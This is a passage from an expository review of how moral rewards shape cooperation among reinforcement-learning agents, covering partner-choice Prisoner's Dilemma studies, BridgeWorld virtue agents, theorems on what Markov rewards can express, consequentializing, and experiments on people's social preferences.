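Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents represent very simplified forms of ethics. They chose norms that encourage cooperation, and they note that an agent with a norm of punishing defectors might behave quite differently.

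### Letting agents choose their partners

The agents in these pairs could not avoid a bad partner. In an earlier study, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues' *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, agents could choose and refuse partners based on the payoffs they expected. Most populations evolved almost full cooperation, but in some, every agent ended up alone. This could happen when agents did not tolerate defection or when refusal and isolation lowered payoffs only slightly.

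*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) describes a similar choice for learning agents. A defector earns more at first, but other agents see what it did and may avoid it. This pressure was enough to make a population of purely selfish agents cooperate. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), learning agents that could choose partners also came to select cooperators in nearly all interactions.

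Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, added moral rewards to this kind of model. McKee and colleagues had mixed agents with different degrees of concern for others, whereas these populations mixed different kinds of moral reward. They contained nine types of agent: the selfish one, four prosocial ones from the earlier study (all but the mixed agent), and an antisocial counterpart of each of those four:

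| Prosocial agent | Antisocial counterpart | The counterpart's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Anti-utilitarian | The total game reward with a minus sign |
| Deontological | Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time |
| Virtue-equality | Virtue-inequality | Higher when the two payoffs are further apart |
| Virtue-kindness | Virtue-aggression | 5 for defecting |

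Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the other types. In every episode, each agent saw each of the other 15 agents' last move and picked one agent to play. The two then played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each knowing only the other's last move. After all 16 games, every agent updated two neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing, and both learned from the same reward. Agents picked a partner at random 10% of the time and a move at random 5% of the time. Tennant and colleagues ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

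An agent that others avoided still played the game it set up itself, and the partner it picked could not refuse. Being unpopular therefore hurt an agent much less than it did in the model of Ashlock and colleagues.

The February 2026 version of the paper gives payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 for cooperating with a defector and 1 for mutual defection. The poster that Tennant and colleagues presented in 2024 has the same main findings but lists these payoffs as 3, 4, 1 and 2. The results in the 2026 version fit its own payoffs but not the poster's. In several populations, the lower of the two players' payoffs averaged less than 1, which is the smallest payoff possible in the poster's version.

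### How much the populations cooperated

Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority. Utilitarian agents took longer to learn to cooperate. Kind agents defected more for a time, and cooperation in their population fell to about 60% before recovering. With a deontological majority, cooperation settled at about 60%. It was lower with a majority of equality-seekers, and lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority, because mutual defection produces the smallest total payoff.

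The 70% figure is close to what the mixture of types would produce anyway. In a population with a utilitarian majority, ten of the 16 agents (62.5%) are utilitarian, kind or deontological, and all three types learn to cooperate almost all the time. A population with a deontological majority also has ten such agents, so the number of cooperative agents can't explain why it did worse. It did worse because of whom the agents chose as partners.

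Partner choice separates moral rewards that led to identical behaviour in the pairs. Suppose an agent has learned to cooperate and expects a partner to repeat its last move:

| Agent | Reward for choosing a cooperator | Reward for choosing a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 | 5 |
| Virtue-equality | 1 | 0, or 1 if it defects too |
| Deontological | 0, or −5 if it defects by accident | 0 |

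A utilitarian agent gains by finding another cooperator. A kind agent gets 5 points for cooperating with anyone, so it gains nothing by choosing one partner over another. The deontological agent is the only one of the four that does better with a defector.

### The norm-follower that seeks out defectors

A deontological agent gets at most 0 points, which it receives whenever it follows its norm. But 5% of its moves are random, and half of those are defections. It loses 5 points for a random defection only if its partner cooperated last time, so its average loss in those games is 0.125 points. The average loss is larger early in training, when the agent still defects often.

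The network that chooses partners learns from the same reward, so it gradually favours agents that have just defected. The deontological agents in this population mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which repeatedly defected against them. These losses did not change their choices, because they did not learn from their game reward. Many antisocial agents also learned to pick deontological partners and exploit them. Deontological agents earned the lowest game reward of any type, though their moral reward was often high.

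Tennant and colleagues call this behaviour self-sabotaging and warn that narrowly defined norms can harm a whole population. Yet the agent met the only standard its designers gave it. Under this norm, an agent is penalised for one kind of wrong but earns no reward for cooperating with someone who deserves it, so it can satisfy the norm by avoiding everyone it might wrong.

The malicious deontological agent gains 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, and it learned to avoid selfish agents and look for cooperators to exploit. A deontological agent that gained points for cooperating with cooperators, instead of losing points for betraying them, would probably seek out cooperators too. Rewarding cooperation and penalizing betrayal would therefore probably lead to opposite choices of partner, even though they express nearly the same norm.

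*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* studied agents with reputations in populations divided into a majority and a minority. It also found that cooperation could be fair or unfair depending on the exact norms for judging how agents treated their own group and the other group. Fewer norms led to fair cooperation among learning agents than a mathematical analysis of the game's stable outcomes had suggested.

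### How equality-seekers changed the selfish agent

Selfish agents learned to defect almost all the time in most populations. With a utilitarian majority, their cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. The exception was the population with a majority of equality-seekers, where the selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time. According to Tennant and colleagues, the equality-seekers cooperated about as often, and this must have led the selfish agent to do the same.

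That explanation leaves out why a selfish agent would gain by cooperating. The equality reward may be the reason. With these payoffs, an equality-seeker gets 1 if both players make the same move and 0 if they make different ones. It knows its partner's last move, so if partners tend to repeat themselves, its best policy is to copy that move, as in tit-for-tat. A selfish agent whose partners all copied its last move would get 3 points per game by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting. Unconditional cooperators give it no such incentive, because they cooperate whatever it does.

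On this account, the equality-seekers act as conditional cooperators without having been given a norm of reciprocity. Confirming this would require separate figures for how they responded to cooperators and to defectors, but Tennant and colleagues report only overall rates. The selfish agent may also have failed to settle on a policy because the other agents' behaviour was so unstable. Each of the 20 runs had only one selfish agent, so the finding needs a larger test.

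The equality-seekers had the most equal payoffs of any population, but they did not create an especially good society. Their average equality score still never rose above 0.7, and mutual defection contributed as much to this score as mutual cooperation did.

### Whether the labels fit

The "deontological" reward is based on a norm of conditional cooperation that economists have observed in experiments. Tennant and colleagues cite both this research and Kant, but Kant's ethics has different requirements. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes a deontological system as one that treats certain actions as forbidden regardless of their consequences. Before acting, the system must also check that its principle could coherently apply to everyone in a similar situation.

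The simulated agent does neither. Breaking its norm carries a penalty of 5 points, and an agent that also learned from its game reward might accept that penalty when exploitation earned enough. It also does not examine the principle behind its actions. Its plan of choosing only defectors could not work if every agent followed the norm and never defected, because there would be no defectors to choose. A Kantian test might therefore have rejected the behaviour that the "deontological" reward produced.

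The two "virtue" rewards have a similar problem. Tennant and colleagues distinguish virtues from norms and consequences partly by their source, with virtues coming from inside the agent and norms from society. But the reward formulas don't include the source. The equality reward depends only on payoffs and the kindness reward only on the agent's action, so they could just as well represent a society's fairness rule and its duty to help others.

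These objections apply to conclusions about moral philosophy drawn from the simulations. The results still hold for the reward formulas themselves, and the population study shows that agents with different formulas can affect each other in ways that are hard to predict.

### Virtue as a disposition that changes

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) models virtue as a trait that an agent develops through experience. This is closer to Aristotle's view that a virtue is a lasting disposition between two extremes and that practical wisdom comes with practice.

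The agents live in BridgeWorld, which has a central island and four islands around it. Food grows on only one of the outer islands at a time. Every day, each agent crosses a bridge to look for food, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. Agents can ask each other where the food is, call for help and beg. An agent loses nothing by telling the truth, but sharing food leaves it with less, and a failed rescue kills both agents.

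Each agent has three virtues, each represented by a number between −1 and +1. Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceit to truthfulness. An agent shares food if its generosity is above 0 and tells the truth if its honesty is above 0. It attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, a random number between −1 and +1.

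Each agent has a score for how well it is achieving a goal set by the designer. The score is called *eudaimonia*, after Aristotle's term for flourishing. After an agent responds to another, the program strengthens the virtue responsible if the response raised this score and weakens it if the score fell. Stenseke tested three goals: self-interest, earning praise and avoiding blame, and a combination of selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same goal, called a *moral exemplar*.

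He ran each version ten times, with 100 agents that all had the same goal, for 1,000 days. The program replaced agents that died with new ones, which usually inherited the average virtues of two others. The death rate in the results is the average number of deaths per day divided by five:

| Goal | Death rate without exemplars | Death rate with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not applicable |
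| Self-interest | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless aims combined | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Copying an exemplar made selfish agents worse for the group, because the most successful selfish agent was also the least helpful. Agents that sought praise did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing. Stenseke explains that praise encouraged reckless rescues and excessive giving.

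Under BridgeWorld's rules, the best level of courage is 0, exactly halfway between cowardice and recklessness. If c is the strength of the current, a rescue succeeds with probability (1 − c)/2. An attempted rescue leads to 1 + c deaths on average, while leaving someone in the water leads to one death if nobody else helps, so an attempt saves lives on average only when c is below 0. Honesty has no such middle point, because an honesty of 0.1 leads to the same behaviour as an honesty of 1. Stenseke accepts that some values may simply be good and not a balance between extremes.

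A critic could call the model a form of consequentialism, because outcomes determine which virtues its agents develop. Stenseke answers that outcomes guide only the learning, while the agent's character produces its actions. But the utilitarian agent of Tennant and colleagues also learns from outcomes and then acts on what it has learned, so this answer does not fully separate the two. Stenseke's agents differ because they have a few named, inspectable traits, each of which shapes behaviour across many situations. Stenseke also admits that judging the agents by their death rate is a crude utilitarian measure that leaves out values such as equality, freedom and justice.

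Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, propose a third way to model virtue, which leaves the reward unchanged and adds a term to the learning objective that draws the agent's policy towards a chosen kind of behaviour. They suggest training such agents on role-playing games like *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer who must feed a family and can earn extra money by taking bribes. The moral conflict emerges gradually from routine decisions, so an agent could develop a character through many of them. The researchers had not yet trained an agent this way.

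### How common this work is

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed research published before January 2024. Their search of seven databases returned 605 results. They report 62 relevant papers in the introduction but 48 in their description of the selection process. Their table of ethical theories lists 11 different papers as consequentialist, 12 as deontological and four as virtue ethics. Thirteen papers rely on the values of human experts, and two of these also appear under a theory.

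These counts are a rough guide to what researchers intended. Most papers did not name a theory, so the reviewers assigned one. They classed a paper as deontological if it explicitly encoded rules or norms, and often as consequentialist if it did not. This probably makes consequentialism look more popular than it is. The search also required terms such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment", so it would have missed work on social dilemmas that doesn't use such terms.

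The review found that researchers usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, and seldom with an agent based on another theory. Research groups also rarely used the same test environments. Some built games about sharing resources, while two papers trained an agent to play a vegan version of Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts counted as wrong. The two studies by Tennant and colleagues are therefore unusual in testing several moral rewards in the same game.

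Later work has followed up only parts of this comparison. *MoralityGym* offers the kind of shared benchmark that was missing, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out a roadmap for work on virtue. Mohamed and colleagues cite the 2023 study, but they study cooperation between agents that cannot observe each other's rewards. Tennant and colleagues proposed applying their moral rewards to language-model agents next.

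*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) avoids choosing a theory in advance by having its agent learn which reasons create obligations from the feedback of a human or program that acts as a moral judge. The agent still needs a reward to learn how to carry out an obligation, such as rescuing people from the water. Rewarding each rescue would probably teach it to push people in so that it could rescue them more often. The deontological agent did the opposite, avoiding its duty by keeping away from cooperators.

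## What a reward function can and cannot say about right and wrong

A different reward formula might have kept the deontological agent from seeking out defectors. But a whole class of formulas cannot express some moral rules, whatever numbers the designer picks.

A payoff-based preference is a formula that turns everyone's payoffs into a single number. Because payoffs are its only input, it cannot contain a rule against lying. Suppose a man selling a car can tell the buyer his real reason for selling or make one up, and both people earn 3 points either way. Any payoff-based preference gives honesty and lying the same number.

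A tiny gain is then enough to make the agent lie. Selfish, prosocial and utilitarian agents would all lie if the lie earned the seller 3.01 points and still left the buyer with 3. So would an inequity-averse agent whose guilt coefficient is within Fehr and Schmidt's limit.

In practice, lies often change payoffs because liars lose people's trust. An agent can learn to be honest from payoffs alone if lying lowers its later payoffs enough, but it has no reason to stay honest when nobody will find out.

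### Which models the proof covers

| What the social part of the reward depends on | Models | Can it favour honesty when payoffs are the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, now or over time | Inequity aversion, shared reward, social value orientation, the utilitarian and equality agents | No |
| Each person's welfare, weighted by relationship | The moral theory as weights | No |
| The change in what others are likely to do | Social influence | Sometimes, but it may also favour the lie |
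| The agent's own action, sometimes with other information | The kind, mixed and deontological agents | Yes, if the designer counts lying as a wrong action |

A designer can penalize lying by rewarding actions directly, for example by subtracting 5 points whenever a seller lies. Smoothing rewards over time doesn't achieve this, because the smoothed reward still depends only on payoffs. Penalizing lies also requires an environment with an action that counts as lying. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can't say anything, so "defect" has to stand for every kind of wrong.

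Conditional cooperators don't fit in the table because their reciprocity is not in the reward. The same is true of the agents in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017), which are built to start by cooperating, try to avoid being exploited, and try to return to mutual cooperation afterwards.

### Promises and intentions

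Whether an action breaks a promise depends on what happened earlier. In Cleanup, an agent that stays among the apples while the aquifer fills with waste may just be eating, or may be breaking a promise to clean. Most reinforcement learning uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state). If the state contains only the map, the agent gets the same reward for staying whether or not it promised to clean.

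The designer can fix this by adding the promise to the state, but the number of possible states grows quickly as the record gets longer. The Q-learning agents of Tennant and colleagues remembered one round, which gave them four possible states. Remembering ten rounds would give them 4¹⁰, or more than a million. Each run lasted only 10,000 rounds, so an agent would never see most of those states. A designer can keep the record short by storing only the promises that are still open, but must then decide in advance which past events matter morally.

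Intentions are harder because the program cannot observe them. In BridgeWorld, an agent that sends another to the wrong island may be lying, or may not know that the food has moved. The designer could record what each agent last saw and define a lie as a statement that contradicts it. That would separate lies from honest mistakes, but people can also mislead each other with true statements. Two agents might say the same true thing in the same situation, one to help and one to mislead, and a reward based on the state and the action would be the same for both.

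### A price or a prohibition

Suppose the car seller now learns from his earnings minus 5 points for each lie. He will avoid a lie that gains him 4 points but still tell one that gains him 6, because the reward function subtracts points for lying but does not forbid it.

A penalty of 5 for lying deters the seller less when a statement is only possibly a lie or when the gains from a lie continue over time. If a statement has a 10% chance of being a lie, the expected penalty is only 0.5, so the seller will make the statement for a gain of 1. If a single lie brings in 1 extra point in every later round, then at a discount factor of 0.9 the gain is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 points, well above the penalty.

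A large enough penalty can work like a prohibition when the designer knows every payoff in the game. If payoffs run from 1 to 4 and the discount factor is 0.9, the best possible future is worth 40 points and the worst is worth 10. No lie can gain more than 30 points, so a penalty of 31 rules out every certain lie. But the seller would still accept a 3% chance of lying for a gain of 1 point, because the expected penalty is only 0.93 points. In a game with high enough payoffs, a lie could gain more than 31 points, and the same penalty would no longer rule out every certain lie.

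Philosophers sometimes represent an absolute rule with an infinite penalty. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of a rule against lying, under which each person assigns infinite disvalue to their own lies. This doesn't work for an agent that makes mistakes. In the population study by Tennant and colleagues, 5% of moves were random, so any agent that met a cooperator might betray it by accident. With an infinite penalty for betrayal, the expected value of any policy would be minus infinity once the agent met a cooperator, and a careful policy would score no better than a reckless one.

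A designer can instead remove the forbidden action from the agent's options. This is a real prohibition, since no reward, however large, can lead the agent to take that action. But it depends on the program detecting every forbidden action, and it fails if all the available actions are forbidden.

### When a goal fits a Markov reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. (The discount factor may vary from one event to another.)

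Four of the conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The preferences must cover every pair of options and must not form a cycle. If someone prefers one option to another, mixing each with the same chance of a third must not change that preference. The fourth condition, *continuity*, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

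An absolute ban on breaking promises violates continuity, which requires that some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes be exactly as good as the middle one. Let A be keeping a promise and earning 10 points, B keeping it and earning nothing, and C breaking it. Someone who accepts the ban ranks B above any gamble between A and C that carries some chance of C. With no chance of C, the gamble is A, which is better than B. So no probability of C makes the gamble exactly as good as B.

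The fifth condition allows an event to weaken a preference between two futures by some factor from 0 to 1, but not to reverse it. An agent might reasonably prefer eating apples to cleaning until it promises to clean, and then prefer cleaning. No Markov reward can represent this reversal unless the agent's later observations include the promise.

Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four conditions are enough if the reward is allowed to depend on the entire history. The reward for each event is then how much that event changes the value of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require perfect memory, which no real agent has.

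### Treating like cases alike

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can give an agent through a Markov reward. It defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. Its main theorem is that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

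The theorem applies to finite environments with fixed discount factors and deterministic policies and rewards. It compares policies by their expected return from the starting state and does not cover how the agent learns.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of an agent that may walk in any direction on a grid, as long as it always walks in the same one. A moral rule with the same structure is that a judge may be lenient or strict but must treat two similar defendants alike. Suppose the state shows only which case the judge is hearing. For "lenient both times" to score higher than "lenient, then strict", leniency in the second case must earn more reward than strictness. For "strict both times" to score higher than "strict, then lenient", strictness in the second case must earn more than leniency. These conditions can't both hold, so no reward function can express the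 rule.

The designer could add the first verdict to the state, or use two rewards instead of one. One reward gives +1 for leniency in the first case and −1 for leniency in the second, and the other reverses the signs. Without discounting, a consistent judge scores 0 on both, and an inconsistent judge scores −1 on one of them, so requiring at least 0 on both expresses the rule. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives the general result that several rewards together can always pick out any set of deterministic policies. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a judge who tossed a coin in each case would also average 0 on both rewards.

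Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A moral rule that allows several very different ways of life may therefore have no suitable Markov reward, although results from random tasks are weak evidence of how often real moral rules cause this problem.

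### Strict priorities, the worst off, and risk

A designer who already knows what a good agent would do in every state can easily write a reward that gives 1 point for the right action and 0 for anything else. Skalse and Abate (2024) accept this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, but argue that the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy. They prove three theorems about such rankings.

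Some goals combine several rewards, such as one for each person in a group. If a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way as such a goal, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can too, provided the states, actions, discount factor and rules of the environment stay the same. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express most other ways of combining the rewards.

Suppose the aim is to help whoever is worst off. One policy always gives food to Ann, who gets 4 points while Ben gets 0. Another always gives it to Ben, with the points reversed. A third decides by coin toss, so each expects 2 points. The third policy is best for the worst-off person, but under any weighted sum of their points, its value is halfway between the other two, so it can never be higher than both. A single reward can express this aim only if the same person is worst off under every policy.

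A weighted sum of rewards also cannot represent strict priority, such as a rule that honesty comes first and earnings only break ties. A policy can lie with an extremely small probability, and any positive weight on earnings makes some such probability worth accepting. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as when the most honest policy always earns the most too.

Skalse and Abate compare this theorem to economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under certain assumptions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For social preferences, the theorem means that a single Markov reward built from everyone's long-run returns has to be roughly utilitarian, though it may give some people more weight than others.

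Inequity aversion avoids the theorem's limit only by adding memory. A designer can calculate any penalty for unequal payoffs within a single step. But inequality in total earnings is not a weighted sum, so the theorem rules out penalizing it unless the state includes more information. Hughes and colleagues added that information by letting each agent observe everyone's smoothed rewards.

The second theorem concerns risk. Over a whole mission, a rescue team might prefer saving five people for certain to taking an even chance of saving 11 or nobody, although the gamble saves 5.5 people on average. Economists model such caution with a curve on which each extra person saved adds less value. According to the theorem, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the total return if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. This is because two rewards that rank all conceivable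 trajectories the same way can differ only in their scale and starting point. However, a designer who knows exactly which trajectories are possible in an environment can sometimes find a reward that works there.

Skalse and Abate's third theorem covers *modal* tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as what does. Their example is an instruction to remain able to return to the starting point, and a moral example is "never leave anyone without a way out". Closing a door traps someone in a room with one exit but not in a room with two. The theorem states that some ordinary reward can express such a rule in any one known environment, but that no ordinary reward can express it in every environment, unless the rule doesn't actually depend on what is possible. A designer would therefore need to work out the exits in advance, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent that learns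 about unfamiliar places.

All three theorems concern ordinary rewards. Skalse and Abate note that specialised learning methods already exist for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some modal tasks. A modeller who wants one of these values has to change the learning method as well as the reward.

### Can every moral theory maximise something?

Many philosophers would object that these limits show little about morality itself. They *consequentialize* other theories, restating them as instructions to bring about the best outcome. In the method James Dreier described in 1993, whatever is relevant to an act under a theory counts as part of the act's consequences. If breaking promises is wrong, a world that contains a broken promise is worse for that reason. If the rule against breaking promises is absolute, avoiding a broken promise takes strict priority over everything else. Douglas Portmore's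 *Consequentializing moral theories* argues that any plausible theory can be restated this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a case where the simple version fails. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. If broken promises are just bad, one is better than two, so Abe should break his, which conflicts with common sense. Consequentializers usually answer that Abe should rank outcomes from his own position, counting his own broken promise for more than other people's.

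Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, replies that some theories still resist. On his definition, consequentialism requires exactly one ranking of possible worlds, with an act being right if and only if it leads to the best world available. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: the right choice between the same worlds does not depend on who is choosing. Abe's duty to his own promise breaks this condition.
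- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one available act is always right. A theory with several absolute rules breaks this condition if the rules can conflict.
- *Dominance*: if one option is right and another is wrong in some situation, the second is never right when the first is also available.

Brown's example for dominance is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. When the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the minimum is 96, so the act that produces 100 is right and the act that produces 80 is wrong. If an option that produces 60 replaces the one that produces 120, the minimum drops to 80 and both acts are right. No fixed ranking of the options gives both results.

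Defenders have replies to each point. Dreier regards theories that allow dilemmas as implausible, and Portmore's thesis, as *Going Algorithmic* quotes it, covers only theories that are at least "remotely plausible". Other defenders let the ranking depend on the agent, or let it be circular, so that every option is worse than some other option. Brown answers that making the ranking depend on the agent means giving up the idea of a single good that everyone should maximise. The dispute is therefore partly about how broadly to define "consequentialism".

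Brown's first condition causes no trouble for multi-agent learning, because each agent has its own reward. Abe's reward can penalize his own broken promises but not Bert's. The other two conditions matter more. An agent always has at least one highest-valued option, even if every option breaks a rule. Subtracting 5 points from each option would not change its choice, so it would act the same as if no option broke a rule. Brown's 80% rule also requires the agent's state to show which other options are available.

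### What the restatement costs a modeller

Consequentializing is compatible with the theorems about Markov rewards. A philosopher can rank entire worlds and put every world with a consistent judge above every world with an inconsistent one. Training a learning agent requires breaking that ranking down into a separate number for each step, and the judge's rule can't be broken down this way. Getting around the problem requires a larger state, several rewards or a different learning method.

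A philosopher can count a person's motive as part of the outcome, but a modeller can do this only if the program has a variable that represents the motive.

Translating a moral theory into a reward function can also lose the theory's explanation of why an act is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers consequentialize a moral theory for purely practical reasons, such as applying decision theory to it under uncertainty. They accept that the new version may give the wrong account of why an act is wrong. Modellers are in much the same position, because a reward of −5 for lying can produce honest behaviour whether lying is wrong because it harms people, breaks a duty or shows bad character. A simulated agent's honesty is therefore not evidence for one of these explanations over the others.

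The most general way to restate a moral theory in terms of outcomes is to start with the theory's verdicts and rank outcomes to match. The modeller must already know which act is right before writing the reward, so an agent's correct behaviour shows only that the reward was written properly. The simulation can still show what happens when such agents interact, as it did when deontological agents began choosing defectors.

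### Virtue as a lasting disposition

Majid Ghasemi and Mark Crowley raise a different objection in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025). They argue that rules are brittle in unfamiliar situations, and that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to exploit the formula. They treat virtue as a property of an agent's policy as a whole, so an honest agent stays honest when its partners, incentives or surroundings change. They propose testing this by swapping the agent's partners or reversing its incentives after training.

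Their proposal has four parts. First, agents would learn from imperfect examples of good conduct. Second, they would keep separate rewards for separate values. The third part builds on the method of Vishwanath and colleagues, which pulls a policy towards a chosen model of good behaviour. Researchers have since tried this in a simple game inspired by *Papers, Please*, in which the agent chose the honest action more often as they strengthened the pull. The fourth part would draw on more traditions, such as Confucian ideas about the duties of particular roles and the Daoist preference for minimal interference.

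The agent maximises its expected reward minus a weight times its distance from the model policy, so a large enough reward can still draw it away from good behaviour. Ghasemi and Crowley's sketch of a complete system deals with this by adding a filter that first blocks forbidden actions. A second component then chooses between a virtuous policy and a utilitarian one, depending on the context.

Ghasemi and Crowley have not yet built this system, and the tests they propose would measure stability more than virtue. A cruel agent could also keep its habits when its partners changed, so someone still has to decide which habits are good. Ghasemi and Crowley also leave open whether such methods can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single reward. They suggest that if the methods can't, the limit may lie in standard reinforcement learning.

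## Laboratory experiments on what people care about besides money

The limits of payoff formulas matter for simulating people only if people care about something besides payoffs. Economists test this by having volunteers divide real money, usually between themselves and a stranger they will never meet. Early results seemed to show that people dislike inequality. Later experiments separated this dislike from other possible motives and found that it explained much less than Fehr and Schmidt's formula suggests, at least among students.

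### The case for inequity aversion

People often refuse low offers in the Ultimatum Game, even though refusing leaves both players with nothing. Most people also give something in the Dictator Game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

Inequity aversion explains refusals in the ultimatum game and giving in the dictator game with two numbers, an envy weight α and a guilt weight β. If the proposer keeps $8 and offers $2, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to the responder and refusing is worth 0, so a responder refuses if α is above 1/3. A dictator gives away half if β is above 1/2, because each dollar given costs $1 but closes the gap by $2. Below 1/2 the dictator gives nothing, so the formula does not predict that anyone would give $2 out of $10.

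In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) pointed out that several motives could explain the same choice in these games. Refusing an unfair offer reduces inequality but also punishes the proposer. Someone who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma may want to prevent a gap in payoffs or to raise the total. A formula based on inequality could therefore fit the results well even if people had other motives.

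### Equality, the total and the worst-off

To separate the motives, Charness and Rabin ran 29 short games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. Leaving aside how the other player has behaved, they model a player's utility as (1 − w) times the player's own payoff plus w times the other's. Peysakhovich and Lerer used the same mixture for their prosocial agents, but Charness and Rabin let w differ depending on whether the player is ahead or behind.

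Fehr and Schmidt's formula sets w to β for a player who is ahead and −α for one who is behind. Charness and Rabin's "social-welfare preferences" make w positive in both cases, but larger when the player is ahead. The two theories therefore disagree only about whether people who are behind want to reduce the other player's payoff or are still willing to help.

In these games one player, B, simply chose between two outcomes:

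| Options (A's payoff, B's payoff) | What the second option does | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (750, 400) | Helps A at no cost, but leaves B behind | 69% |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | Costs B 25, gives A 350, leaves B behind | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| (300, 600) or (700, 500) | Costs B 100, gives A 400, leaves B behind | 33% |
| (200, 700) or (600, 600) | Costs B 100, gives A 400, leaves them equal | 73% |
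| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | Destroys everything and removes the gap | 0% |

The 31% who refused to give A a gift that would have cost them nothing are the best evidence of envy in the data. But about half of the participants paid to put someone else ahead of them, which an inequity-averse person would never do. Participants were more than twice as likely to help when helping left the two players equal as when it cost the same but left the helper behind, which both theories predict.

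In the last row, nobody refused 200 when no proposer had offered it, which suggests that people refuse ultimatum offers to punish the proposer. This evidence is weaker than it looks because these groups seldom refused anything. Even when A had first passed up an equal split, only 9% to 12% of participants destroyed the money.

In the two-player games where only B chose, inequity aversion was compatible with 75% of choices and social-welfare preferences with 97%. Social-welfare preferences did better partly because they rule out fewer choices. Where each theory allowed only one option, social-welfare preferences correctly predicted 87% of choices and inequity aversion 46%.

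Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, added a third person, which let them separate concern for the total from concern for whoever has least. Their 586 participants were attending introductory economics lectures in Berlin. Each chose one of three ways to divide some German marks, knowing that the choice would count only if they were later assigned the role of person 2. Four of the tests, with 30 participants each, show the pattern:

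| Payoffs to person 1, the chooser and person 3 | Option that inequity aversion predicts | Share choosing each option |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 8, 5 / 13, 8, 3 / 10, 8, 1 | Third | 70% / 27% / 3% |
| 16, 7, 5 / 13, 8, 3 / 10, 9, 1 | Third | 77% / 13% / 10% |
| 14, 4, 5 / 11, 4, 6 / 8, 4, 7 | Third | 60% / 7% / 33% |
| 11, 12, 2 / 8, 12, 3 / 5, 12, 4 | First | 27% / 20% / 53% |

In the first test, the option that scores best on Fehr and Schmidt's formula takes money from the poorest person in order to take more from the richest, and one participant chose it. In the second, the same choice would also have earned the chooser 2 marks more than the first option, but 27 of 30 participants still turned it down. In the third, the choice didn't affect the lowest payoff, and most people chose the largest total. In the fourth, about half gave the poorest person 2 extra marks, even though this lowered the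 total by 4 and increased inequality as the formula measures it.

When Engelmann and Strobel analysed the tests together, both the total and the lowest payoff helped explain people's choices, while inequality added nothing significant. But when they left out the lowest payoff, inequality became a strong predictor. A researcher who doesn't measure concern for the worst-off can therefore mistake it for a dislike of inequality. A modeller can make the same mistake, because an agent with a penalty for inequality and an agent that cares about the worst-off will often act the same way, though they would act differently in the first of these tests.

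### Whether economics students are unusual

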